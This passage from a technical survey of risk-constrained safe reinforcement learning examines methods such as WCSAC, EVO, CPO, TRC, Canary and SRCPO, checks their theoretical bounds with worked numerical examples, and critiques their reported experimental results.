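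On ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25 and five training runs each, Safe Langevin SAC had the lowest mean cost in seven, counting one tie, and a mean cost below 25 in all ten. Compared with the quantile version of WCSAC, it was safer on several speed-limit tasks but less cautious in navigation:

| Task | Cost, WCSAC | Cost, Safe Langevin SAC | Return, WCSAC | Return, Safe Langevin SAC |
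| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant, speed limit | 10.6 | 3.6 | 2,846 | 3,104 |
| Walker, speed limit | 29.1 | 5.1 | 2,705 | 3,004 |
| Car, reach goal | 6.8 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 22.2 |
| Point, reach goal | 3.2 | 16.9 | 5.5 | 11.0 |

These costs are all means, but the algorithm limits the average of the worst half of outcomes ($\alpha = 0.5$). That average can be at most twice the mean, so a mean of 12.5 or less is enough to show that the limit held. Seven of the ten tasks pass this check. For the other three, including the point robot's, the published figures are not enough to tell whether the limit held. In a driving simulator, no method met the limit of 0.1 collisions or departures from the road per episode.

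The experiments also do not show that the new multiplier caused the improvement. Keswani and colleagues varied the number of reward critics, the optimisers and $\alpha$, but never compared a multiplier updated from episodes with one updated from the critic. They also held $\lambda$ fixed for the first 100,000 steps, so it could not respond to violations when critic errors are worst. After that, $\lambda$ changes on every step, even though new evidence arrives only when an episode ends. A single very bad episode can therefore raise $\lambda$ thousands of times before that episode leaves the window.

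### Fitting the extremes

A window of 20 episodes contains two from the worst tenth and none, on average, from the worst hundredth. Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate. For a wide class of distributions, the amount by which a variable exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. This has a scale $h$ and a shape $\xi$, and larger $\xi$ means a heavier tail. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fit it to the episodes that cost more than the mean and then require

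$$\text{mean cost} + \frac{h}{\xi}\Big((1-r)^{-\xi} - 1\Big) \leq d,$$

where $r$ is the share of above-mean episodes that the limit should cover. If 30% of episodes cost more than the mean and $r = 0.9$, the left-hand side estimates the cost that 3% of episodes exceed. With $h = 10$, the margin on top of the mean is 23 for a light tail ($\xi$ close to 0) and 43 for a heavy one ($\xi = 0.5$). This is a limit on VaR, so it leaves open how bad the last 3% are.

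If the shape of the tail is known, a limit on CVaR gives a tighter bound on how often cost exceeds the budget. Keswani and colleagues prove that if costs beyond VaR follow this distribution with $\xi$ close to 0, a policy whose CVaR is within budget exceeds the budget in at most $\alpha/e$ of episodes. At $\alpha = 0.1$, this is 3.7%, compared with the general bound of 10%.

Gao and colleagues trained their algorithm, EVO, six times on each of eight tasks, with ten million steps per run and a cost budget of 25. Its average cost fell below the budget and stayed there, whereas WCSAC's exceeded it on a car-driving task and a speed-limit task. The generalised Pareto distribution fitted the recorded costs better than a Gaussian did. Twenty samples were usually enough for the fit, which took under ten seconds in runs of about twelve hours.

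They also scored each method by dividing its average return by its rate of violations, then scaled the results so that the five methods' scores add up to about 1. EVO scored highest on seven tasks. On the point-robot goal task it scored 0.275 against 0.172 for WCSAC, but on the four speed-limit tasks Sauté RL was within 0.006 of EVO. Neither the return nor the violation rate can be recovered from the score alone. The comparison with WCSAC is also hard to interpret, because Gao and colleagues describe only the Gaussian version of WCSAC and list a PPO setting for it that the original algorithm does not have.

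The method uses the mean as its threshold, but the theory requires a high threshold. This is a more serious problem than those in the evaluation. For the 90/10 policy, every episode above the mean of 10 costs exactly 100, while the fitted curve normally puts most of its probability just above the threshold. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can fail when the threshold is too low for the data.

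To get more extreme samples, EVO reuses old episodes and multiplies their costs by the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the old policy's. This gives the right mean but the wrong tail, because an old cost of 20 with a ratio of 3 enters the fit as a cost of 60, which may never have occurred. Importance sampling should instead use the ratio to weight each episode and leave its cost unchanged.

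The most serious weakness is that EVO uses mean cost to set its margin against the tail. After each update, the share of the tail that the limit covers grows if mean cost is over budget and shrinks if it is under. For the 90/10 policy, whose mean cost is within budget, the margin would shrink to zero, leaving only the ordinary limit on average cost.

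## Limiting the harm a single policy update can do

Under the Lagrangian method, a policy can exceed its budget for many updates before the penalty grows large enough to correct it. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead predicts the cost of each new policy before the agent runs it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents it as the first general policy-search method to guarantee that every policy during training nearly satisfies its constraints, even when the policy is a neural network. The guarantee applies to mean discounted cost, and later methods extend it to the tail.

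### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

The prediction has to come from episodes of the old policy $\pi$, because the new policy $\pi'$ has not run yet. It relies on the cost advantage $A_C^{\pi}(s,a)$, the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of acting as $\pi$ usually does. If $J_C$ is mean discounted cost, an identity from Kakade and Langford (2002) gives the exact difference between the two policies:

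$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi',\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

Here $s\sim\pi'$ is a state drawn from those that $\pi'$ visits, with later visits discounted. The agent does not yet know which states those are. CPO therefore uses the states that the old policy visited, which gives the surrogate

$$L_C(\pi') = J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

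Suppose a robot enters a crowd with probability 0.1 and, once there, drives fast with probability 0.1, at a cost of 100. Ignoring discounting, its mean cost is $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$. An update raises both probabilities to 0.2. The surrogate evaluates each change with the other probability still at 0.1, so each adds 1 and the predicted mean cost is 3. The true mean cost is $100 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 4$, because the robot enters the crowd more often and also drives fast more often once there.

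The missing 1 comes from the product of the two changes, so it shrinks quickly as the update gets smaller. CPO limits the KL divergence of each update, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With a KL limit of 0.01 in each state, both probabilities can rise only to about 0.145. The surrogate then predicts a cost of 1.9, and the real cost is 2.1.

Achiam and colleagues bound this error in general. The distributions of visited states differ by at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average total variation distance between the policies, which is half the summed absolute difference in their action probabilities. In each state, the resulting error is at most the largest expected advantage, $\epsilon = \max_s |\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)]|$. Pinsker's inequality limits the average distance to $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ when the average KL divergence is at most $\delta$.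 Together these give

$$J_C(\pi') \leq L_C(\pi') + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from summing the error over the steps of an episode. The other arises because a single changed action can alter every state that follows.

### Computing the update

At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted return among those whose surrogate cost $L_C$ is at most $d$ and whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most $\delta$. The KL limit defines the trust region, which CPO takes from trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an earlier method without cost constraints.

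Solving this exactly for a neural network is impractical, so CPO replaces the return and cost with straight-line approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. Let $x$ be the change in the parameters, $g$ the gradient of return, $b$ the gradient of cost, and $c$ the amount by which the current policy exceeds the budget (negative if it is within budget). The problem becomes

$$\max_x \; g^\top x \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + b^\top x \leq 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}x^\top H x \leq \delta,$$

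where the matrix $H$ describes how strongly each combination of parameter changes alters the action probabilities. The solution has the form

$$x = \frac{1}{w}H^{-1}(g - \lambda b).$$

The number $w$ scales the step to fit the trust region, and $\lambda$ is the weight on cost. CPO calculates $\lambda$ from scratch at every update, so no penalty carries over from earlier batches.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, $H$ is the identity matrix, and $\delta = 0.5$, so each step has length at most 1. Let $g = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.6, 0.8)$.

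| Current mean cost | Step | Change in return | Change in cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| at least 0.6 under budget | $(1, 0)$ | +1 | +0.6 |
| exactly at the budget | $(0.8, -0.6)$ | +0.8 | 0 |
| more than 1 over budget | $(-0.6, -0.8)$ | −0.6 | −1 |

In the first row, the constraint doesn't affect the update, so its Lagrange multiplier is 0. In the second, the multiplier is 0.6 and the policy moves along the constraint boundary. In the third, no step inside the trust region can bring the cost back within its limit, so CPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores return.

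Real networks have too many parameters for CPO to invert $H$ directly, so it uses the conjugate gradient method to approximate the result. It then shortens the step until the sampled estimates of cost and KL divergence meet their limits.

Several later methods change how the update works near or beyond the cost limit. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) first takes the best step for return, then moves to the nearest policy that meets the approximate cost limit. Starting at the budget in the example, this gives the step $(0.64, -0.48)$ and a gain of 0.64. Starting 1.2 over budget, it gives $(-0.08, -1.44)$, which returns to the budget at once but leaves the trust region. The paper's bound on the violation therefore grows with the starting excess. Across four control tasks, the paper reports 3.5 times fewer violations than earlier methods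 and about 15% more reward.

*SB-TRPO* (2025), designed for constraints that allow no cost, requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest cost reduction it could make. With a fraction of one half, the recovery step in the table becomes $(0.39, -0.92)$, which cuts cost by 0.5 and raises return by 0.39. Such a step always exists, so the method needs no separate recovery rule. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) adds a barrier to the distance measure, which keeps the trust region inside the region that CPO would allow. As the barrier weakens, the update approaches CPO's.

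### What CPO did in its first experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two kinds of task. In Circle, an agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 on every step outside a band narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects apples and must avoid bombs. The agents were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid, and their policies were small networks with two hidden layers.

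CPO brought cost almost directly to the limit and kept it there. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region usually met the limit by the end of training but overshot or undershot it on the way. In Ant-Circle, the Lagrangian method's cost stayed near the limit until about update 350, when the ant learned to run, and then spiked because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. In the point-mass tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but could greatly reduce the return.

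A fixed penalty was even harder to set. In Ant-Circle, a penalty weight of 1 led to very large costs, while with a weight of 5 the agent never learned to earn any reward.

Most of these curves show a modified cost, so they are less direct evidence of safety. To allow for approximation errors, CPO limited the sum of the real cost and a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon (within the next 20 steps for the ant and the humanoid). The main plots show this sum for every task except the point mass in Gather. In a separate comparison on the real cost, the added estimate almost entirely made up for the errors, and CPO nearly met the limit without it.

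### How much excess the guarantee permits

Because the surrogate cost is at most $d$, the bound permits the real mean cost after an update to exceed the budget by $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. For a KL limit of 0.01, a discount of 0.99 and a maximum expected cost advantage of 1, this is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99 \times 1}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}400 .$$

If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of an episode cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. The bound therefore excludes nothing. The same is true at other common discounts:

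| $\gamma$ | Permitted excess | Largest possible cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 13 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1,400 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 5,600 | 200 |
| 0.999 | 141,000 | 1,000 |

Achiam and colleagues used a discount of 0.995 and a KL limit of 0.01 in their experiments, with budgets from 0.1 to 10. Limiting the excess to 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$ would require a KL limit of about $5 \times 10^{-9}$. Each update would then move the parameters about 1,400 times less than with a limit of 0.01.

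Fixing $\epsilon$ at 1 can overstate the permitted excess, because $\epsilon$ depends on the new policy and shrinks as the update gets smaller. An unchanged policy has an expected advantage of zero in every state. If all advantages lie between −1 and 1, and the KL limit of 0.01 holds in every state, $\epsilon$ is at most 0.14 and the permitted excess falls to about 200, which is still twice the largest possible cost. Reducing the excess to 1 under the same assumptions would require a KL limit of about 0.00005. But CPO does not guarantee the smaller $\epsilon$, because it limits only the average KL divergence, and the policy can still change completely in a rarely visited state.

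Achiam and colleagues describe a stricter update that includes the error term in the constraint and would keep every policy within budget if the first one is. They rejected it because its steps would be too small in practice. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports the same difficulty for a version that limits average cost per step.

The unconstrained theory behind TRPO also allows only smaller and smaller policy updates as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the theory's trust region has a radius of $(1-\gamma)/(8\gamma)$, which is about 0.0013 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and zero at $\gamma = 1$, where the only permitted policy is the old one. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) notes that TRPO nevertheless performs best in experiments when $\gamma$ is close to 1. It derives a bound that stays meaningful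 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because it converges to a bound on average reward per step.

The bound also assumes exact values for the old policy's costs and advantages. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) lists three further sources of error in CPO: the finite sample of episodes, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate gradient method. The paper's algorithm avoids the last two by calculating the best new action probabilities directly and then training the network to imitate them. However, the violation bound applies to those probabilities, not to the trained network.

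Every version is still subject to sampling error. A batch in CPO's humanoid task held 50,000 steps, or about 50 full episodes. An accident that happens in 1% of episodes would be missing from about 60% of such batches, and CPO would then overestimate how much of the cost budget is left. Critics can also underestimate cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds an extra cost near unsafe states stored in a memory to correct this. The trust region helps by keeping the new policy close to the one that collected those states.

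The theory does justify the form of the update. At the current policy, the surrogate has the correct value and slope, so a small enough step that lowers predicted cost also lowers real cost. The bound shows that limiting the average KL divergence, which an algorithm can estimate from samples, is enough to control the error, and that steps should be smaller when the horizon is longer. These are good reasons to use a trust region, but evidence that a particular setting is safe has to come from measurements.

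### Trust regions for the tail

CPO would accept the 90/10 policy even if its update had no error, because it limits only the mean cost. One can put a CVaR limit into CPO's form by fixing the Rockafellar–Uryasev threshold, adding the running cost to the state, and treating the excess over the threshold as the cost. This makes the bound worse, because the CVaR formula divides the average excess by $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ and the same $\epsilon$, the bound rises from 1,400 to 14,000.

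*TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2023) estimates CVaR with the same Gaussian formula as the first version of WCSAC, so the estimate depends only on the mean and mean square of discounted cost. CPO's theory bounds the mean, and Kim and Oh derive a similar bound for the mean square. The combined bound on CVaR has an error term divided by the standard deviation of the new policy's cost. This term grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero, even though a policy whose cost hardly varies has almost no tail. Like CPO, the practical algorithm drops the error term and limits the KL divergence instead. When no step can meet the CVaR limit, it minimises the CVaR estimate alone.

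In the experiments, a point robot, a car and a four-legged "doggo" learned to reach goals in Safety Gym, with five training runs each, $\alpha = 0.125$ and a CVaR limit of 0.025. The table gives the share of steps on which a robot violated the constraint.

| Robot | TRC, mean | TRC, reported CVaR | CPO, mean | CPO, reported CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.058 |
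| Car | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Doggo | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.056 |

Kim and Oh calculated the reported CVaR from the mean and variance with the Gaussian formula, so the test relies on the same assumption as the training. The means can be used to check the results without that assumption, because the average cost of the worst eighth of episodes can be at most eight times the mean. For TRC, this upper bound is 0.024 for the point robot and 0.016 for the car, so both met the limit, rounding aside. The bound for the doggo is 0.032, which is too high to show whether it met the limit.

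They also moved policies from simulation to a real wheeled robot, the Jackal, for ten episodes each. TRC never hit an obstacle, while CPO hit one four times. WCSAC also had no collisions but earned a reward of −0.6, against 12.5 for TRC. In ten episodes, a policy that collides up to a quarter of the time could still have no collisions. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2023) later adapted the method to reuse old data. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) developed a risk-averse trust-region method for robots with several limits at once, such as collisions, energy use and balance.

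*CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Leng and colleagues, 2024) presents CVaR-CPO, which also limits CVaR within a trust region but replaces the Gaussian assumption with a distributional critic.

### Cantelli's inequality as a constraint

Canary, the algorithm from Tangri and Calliess, limits the probability of exceeding the budget using only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of episodic cost. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance and any $x > 0$:

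$$\mathbb{P}(C - \mu \geq x) \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + x^2}.$$

The bound follows from Markov's inequality. For any $u \geq 0$, $C - \mu \geq x$ implies $(C - \mu + u)^2 \geq (x+u)^2$. The left-hand side of the second inequality has mean $\sigma^2 + u^2$, so the probability that $C - \mu \geq x$ is at most $(\sigma^2+u^2)/(x+u)^2$. Choosing $u = \sigma^2/x$ minimizes this bound, giving $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+x^2)$. Two-point distributions such as the 90/10 policy reach this limit exactly, so no bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter for every distribution.

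Setting $x = d - \mu$ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\alpha$ gives Canary's constraint, a squared form of the earlier limit on the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation:

$$B = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\sigma^2 - (d-\mu)^2 \leq 0, \qquad \mu \leq d .$$

The second condition is necessary because squaring $d - \mu$ removes its sign. Without it, a policy whose cost is always 190 would pass with a budget of 100. At $\alpha = 0.02$, the budget must be at least seven standard deviations above the mean cost. If a robot's budget is 150 and its mean cost is 100, the standard deviation can be at most about 7.

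### Turning a squared total into step costs

A trust-region method needs quantities that add up over steps, and the square of an episode's total cost does not obviously do so. Canary uses the running cost $y_t$, the total before step $t$. Without discounting, it gives each step the augmented cost

$$\tilde c_t = c_t^2 + 2\,y_t\,c_t .$$

If three steps cost 5, 10 and 45, the running cost $y_t$ before each step is 0, 5 and 15. The augmented costs are 25, 200 and 3,375, which add up to $3{,}600 = 60^2$. The same cost adds more to this total when the running cost is already high, so the policy has to observe $y_t$.

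The square of the mean, $\mu^2$, is harder to handle because it depends on all episodes together, so no step cost can reproduce it. Canary predicts the new mean with CPO's surrogate and squares the prediction. It then solves the same kind of problem as CPO, but with two cost constraints. If no policy in the trust region can bring the predicted mean within budget, Canary reduces the mean as far as possible. If the mean can be within budget but $B$ cannot reach zero, it reduces $B$ as far as possible while keeping the mean within budget. It maximises return only when both constraints can be met.

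For updates of this last kind, Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's bound to the tail:

$$B(\pi_{k+1}) \leq \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\tilde\epsilon + 2d\,\epsilon + \frac{2\epsilon}{\alpha}\Big(\mu_k + \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big)\right],$$

where $\mu_k$ is the current mean cost, and $\epsilon$ and $\tilde\epsilon$ are the largest expected advantages for ordinary and augmented cost. Take the earlier settings with $\alpha = 0.02$, $d = 25$ and $\mu_k = 10$. Even without the first term in the brackets, the bound is about 15 million. If discounted cost is at most 100, its variance is at most 2,500, and $B$ can never exceed 122,500. The bound is over a hundred times too large to exclude anything, and like CPO's it leaves out estimation error. In the experiments Canary used undiscounted cost, for which the bound is infinite.

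### Safety and reward at a 2% limit

The case for Canary therefore rests on its experiments, which are unusually thorough for this field. Tangri and Calliess trained each method 30 times on three tasks, allowing at most 2% of episodes to exceed a budget of 150 for EcoAnt, 100 for PointGoal and 5.5 for IcyLake. PPO had no safety limit, and CPO limited the probability of exceeding the budget directly, by counting episodes over it. The figures are averages over the second half of training.

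| Method | EcoAnt: over budget | Reward | PointGoal: over budget | Reward | IcyLake: over budget | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canary | 0.2% | 81 | 1.1% | 4.0 | 1.6% | 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 123 | 1.5% | 6.4 | 2.0% | 0.93 |
| CPO | 3.0% | 203 | 6.0% | 12.1 | 4.1% | 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8% | 48 | 4.5% | 7.3 | 35.4% | 1.0 |
| PPO | 69.4% | 1,321 | 51.2% | 69.0 | 30.8% | 1.0 |

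Canary stayed within the limit in all 30 runs on EcoAnt and in 87% of runs on each of the other two tasks. CPO never did so on EcoAnt or the second task, and did so in 7% of runs on the third. Canary's violation rate also fluctuated least within a run, which is consistent with its estimates having lower relative variance when most episodes incur some cost.

Canary earned 60% less reward than CPO on EcoAnt, 67% less on PointGoal and 30% less on IcyLake. Part of that loss was unavoidable, since CPO earned its reward while breaking the limit. But on EcoAnt, Canary's violation rate was a tenth of what the limit allowed, so some of the loss came from being safer than required. The closest comparison is with CVaR-CPO on PointGoal, where both methods met the limit in 87% of runs. CVaR-CPO earned more reward there, 6.4 against Canary's 4.0, though the gap is little more than one standard error. Nobody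 has yet compared the methods after adjusting each one to the same violation rate, which would show how much of the loss is due to Cantelli's inequality.

Canary had low violation rates, but many of its policies did not meet its own constraint, which requires the budget to be at least seven standard deviations above the mean cost. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run settled outside the constraint, with the budget typically five or six standard deviations above the mean. Cantelli's inequality therefore did not guarantee a violation rate of at most 2% for these policies. Their violation rates were low because their costs were far less extreme than in the worst distribution with the same mean and variance. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 runs ended inside the constraint.

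At least one IcyLake run was also much worse than the average. Of the 30 runs, 26 stayed below 2%, so for the standard error to be as large as 0.7 percentage points, at least one of the other four must have exceeded the budget in about 10% of episodes or more.

In a separate IcyLake test with 500 seeds and a budget of 15, violation rates settled at between a quarter and half of whatever limit Tangri and Calliess set. A designer could therefore recover some reward by setting a looser limit than the one wanted. A nominal limit of 4% might deliver 2%, but the designer would have to measure the rate to confirm this on another task. The early policies in the IcyLake test were unsafe, with about 35% of episodes going over budget at first. The rate took a median of roughly 20,000 steps to fall from 30% to 10%.

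## Checking what theory promises about the final policy

A bound on a single update doesn't determine which policy training ends with. Other theorems cover the whole of training, and they differ greatly in strength. A global guarantee means that training converges to the best possible policy. A local guarantee, like the one Chow and colleagues proved for the basic Lagrangian method, means that training converges to a policy that no small change improves, which can be much worse. A regret bound limits how much performance the agent loses while learning, compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the first episode.

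### What no algorithm can do quickly

*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy has at least a given mean return and at most a given variance, even when the number of states is finite and the transition probabilities are known. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in its size, and most researchers believe none exists.

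Their proof takes the puzzle of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums and turns it into a decision problem. Half of the episodes end at once with a return of 0. In the others, the agent passes through one state for each number and chooses to gain or lose that amount. The variance of the return is zero only if the gains and losses cancel exactly. For 1, 5, 6 and 10, the agent can gain 1 and 10 and lose 5 and 6. No known method solves the puzzle quickly for every long list of large numbers.

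The problem is much easier when step rewards are small whole numbers. If they lie between $-K$ and $K$ and an episode has $T$ steps, the running total has at most $2KT+1$ possible values. Mannor and Tsitsiklis add this total to the state and use linear programming to approximate the best trade-off between mean and variance as closely as desired. Safety costs are often small whole numbers. If each step has a cost of 0 or 1, an episode of 1,000 steps has only 1,001 possible totals.

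The same approach gives exact solutions to small problems with a CVaR limit. At a fixed threshold $\eta$, the average excess over $\eta$ is an ordinary expected cost on the enlarged state. With whole-number costs, the best threshold is also a whole number, so for a budget of 25, a designer can solve 26 linear programs, one for each $\eta$ from 0 to 25, and keep the policy with the highest return. On a small grid with known probabilities, this gives a correct answer for checking code that will later train a neural network.

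Leaving the running total out of the policy's input makes the problem harder. For policies that see only the current state and time, Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that the variance problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays hard even when all the numbers are small. In their three-step construction, the agent receives a reward of 1 or −1 on the second step and must cancel it on the third, when it can no longer tell from the state which one it received. An agent that knows its running total picks the opposite sign. Without the total, it needs one choice in each state that works for every route into that state, and finding such choices is as hard as solving a large logic puzzle.

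This construction also works for CVaR. The rewards of −1 and 1 become costs of 0 and 1, each cost also counts as reward, and the policy must have a mean return of at least 1 and a CVaR of at most 1. CVaR exceeds the mean unless every episode has the same total cost, so only a policy with a cost of exactly 1 in every episode meets both requirements. Many deep learning methods for CVaR give the network only the current observation, so this harder version of the problem applies to them.

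Limits on a percentile can be computationally hard even when the policy has full memory. Suppose a robot must cross a series of road sections. Crossing a section slowly has a known cost. Crossing it quickly costs nothing unless the robot crashes, and a crash exceeds the budget. To minimise the chance of going over budget, the robot must choose which sections to cross slowly within its budget. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. The nested equation for VaR that Luo and Delage build on does not avoid the difficulty, because it requires a value for every state at every quantile level between 0 and 1. An implementation therefore has to divide the levels into a grid and accept some error.

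### Why following the gradient can end in the wrong place

For expected return, policy gradients reach the best policy in small problems even though the objective is not convex. This is because the objective has a property called gradient domination, which means that if no small change improves the policy, no large change does either. The standard proofs assume that the policy has separate parameters for each state and that training visits every state the best policy would visit.

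CVaR lacks this property because mixing two policies can make it worse than either. Suppose an agent makes one decision. Action A costs 100 with probability 0.06 and otherwise nothing, while action B always costs 50. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the CVaR is 60 for A and 50 for B. If the agent chooses A with probability $p$, the results are:

| $p$ | Mean cost | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
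| 0.5 | 28 | 65 |
| 0.9 | 10.4 | 77 |
| 0.957 | 7.9 | 79 |
| 0.98 | 6.9 | 69 |
| 1 | 6 | 60 |

The mean changes linearly with $p$, but CVaR rises to a peak at about $p = 0.957$. The gradient leads to B from below the peak and to A, the worse action by this measure, from above it. An agent that first learned to minimise mean cost starts near $p = 1$ and stays there, so it never meets a CVaR limit of 55, although B would.

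Fixing the threshold removes the peak. At $\eta = 50$, the average excess is $3p$, so the gradient leads to B from any starting point. At $\eta = 0$, it is $50 - 44p$, and the gradient leads to A. Comparing the two results, 50 for B and 60 for A, shows that B is the better action. An algorithm that uses gradient steps to adjust the policy and threshold together can still get stuck at A.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021) analysed the problem for nested risk measures in *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk*. In their example, one action costs 1 with probability 0.8 and another always costs 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the flat stretch that Greenberg and colleagues call a tail barrier covers every policy that chooses the first action with probability above 0.125. These policies make up seven-eighths of the possible starting points.

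Theoretical results can also bound how far the final policy is from the best one. For CVaR, the bound contains an error term proportional to $1/\alpha$, so lowering $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes that term ten times larger. More training does not shrink it, and some problems reach the bound exactly. The bound also multiplies the error by a coverage factor. This factor is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the best policy visits a state to how often the current policy does, with both frequencies reweighted towards bad outcomes. If the reweighted frequency of some state is a tenth under the best policy and a millionth under the current one, the factor is at least 100,000.

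In one experiment, an agent had to cross a $4 \times 12$ grid beside a cliff. Each step cost 1 and falling cost 100. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the agent learned to take a longer path away from the edge, even when its movements were fully predictable. The shortest path is then best at every $\alpha$, so taking the longer one was a failure of optimisation rather than justified caution.

Under a local guarantee, faster convergence can still lead to a poor policy. *A policy gradient approach for optimization of smooth risk measures* (Vijayan and Prashanth, 2023) bounds how quickly its algorithms approach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero or the constraints on the parameters block any further improvement. In the two-action example, both A and B are stationary points.

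### When training does reach the best policy

One way to obtain a global guarantee is to change the measure of risk. *On the Global Convergence of Risk-Averse Policy Gradient Methods* (Yu and Ying, 2023) uses expected conditional risk measures, a time-consistent family related to nested risk. These measures apply a mixture of mean and CVaR to each step's cost, given what the agent knew one step earlier, and then average the results over all histories. The agent chooses the threshold for the next step's cost as if it were part of its action. The result is an almost ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and Yu and Ying prove convergence to its best policy.

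A later version, *On the Global Convergence of Risk-Averse Natural Policy Gradient Methods*, adds convergence rates for policies with a separate parameter for each table entry. With exact cost estimates and a bonus for random actions, the error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, and the number of iterations hardly depends on the size of the problem.

The work in each iteration depends on $\alpha$ if step costs can take any value between 0 and 1, because the thresholds then have to lie on a grid, which must be finer for smaller $\alpha$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, all weight on CVaR and a total error of at most 1, the paper's formula requires about 1,100 grid intervals at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 10,000 at $\alpha = 0.01$. The table needs an entry for every pair of old and new thresholds, so each state and action needs about 1.2 million entries at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 100 million at $\alpha = 0.01$.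 If step costs can only be 0 or 1, two thresholds are enough.

Like other measures of step costs, this objective can miss harm that builds up over an episode. Suppose one episode in ten enters a hazard at the start and stays there for 100 steps, at a cost of 1 each. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the first of these steps contributes 1, because entry is still uncertain before that step. The cost of each of the other 99 steps is certain given the previous state, so each contributes only its average of 0.1. The total is 10.9, while the CVaR of episodic cost is 100.

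*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) keeps the limit on total cost and searches over thresholds instead. Its algorithm, SRCPO, trains a separate policy for each candidate threshold. Each update mainly increases return if the policy is within the limits and mainly reduces cost if it is not, while a second process learns which threshold gives the highest return after subtracting a large penalty for violations. CVaR needs only one threshold per constraint. Other spectral measures are approximated using several, and the error is inversely proportional to the number of levels in the approximation.

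Kim and colleagues prove that this method converges to the best policy for the constrained problem, and describe the result as the first such guarantee for limits on risk. The policy has to observe the running cost, which enlarges the state space. The theorem assumes that this larger space and the set of thresholds are both finite, and that at each threshold some policy keeps risk strictly below the limits.

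The first assumption is harder to meet with discounting. With a cost of 0 or 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the running discounted cost can have $2^t$ different values after $t$ steps, compared with $t+1$ without discounting. Using several constraints also multiplies the computation. With 26 candidate thresholds for each of three constraints, the exact algorithm would train $26^3 = 17{,}576$ policies. The practical version instead uses one network that takes the thresholds as input.

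In experiments at $\alpha = 0.25$, with five training runs per task, SRCPO earned the highest reward among the methods that met the limits. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its optimality guarantee. But to compare it fairly with other methods, they removed the running cost from the networks' input, so the version they tested does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The results support the algorithm's design but are not evidence that it found the best policies.

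Proofs of convergence also tend to assume that the agent explores enough. Lin and colleagues assume that the agent can eventually reach any safe state from any other, whatever policies its two controllers follow. This ensures that learning doesn't miss part of the safe set. The assumption fails for a robot that can choose to stand still forever.

### Counting the cost of learning

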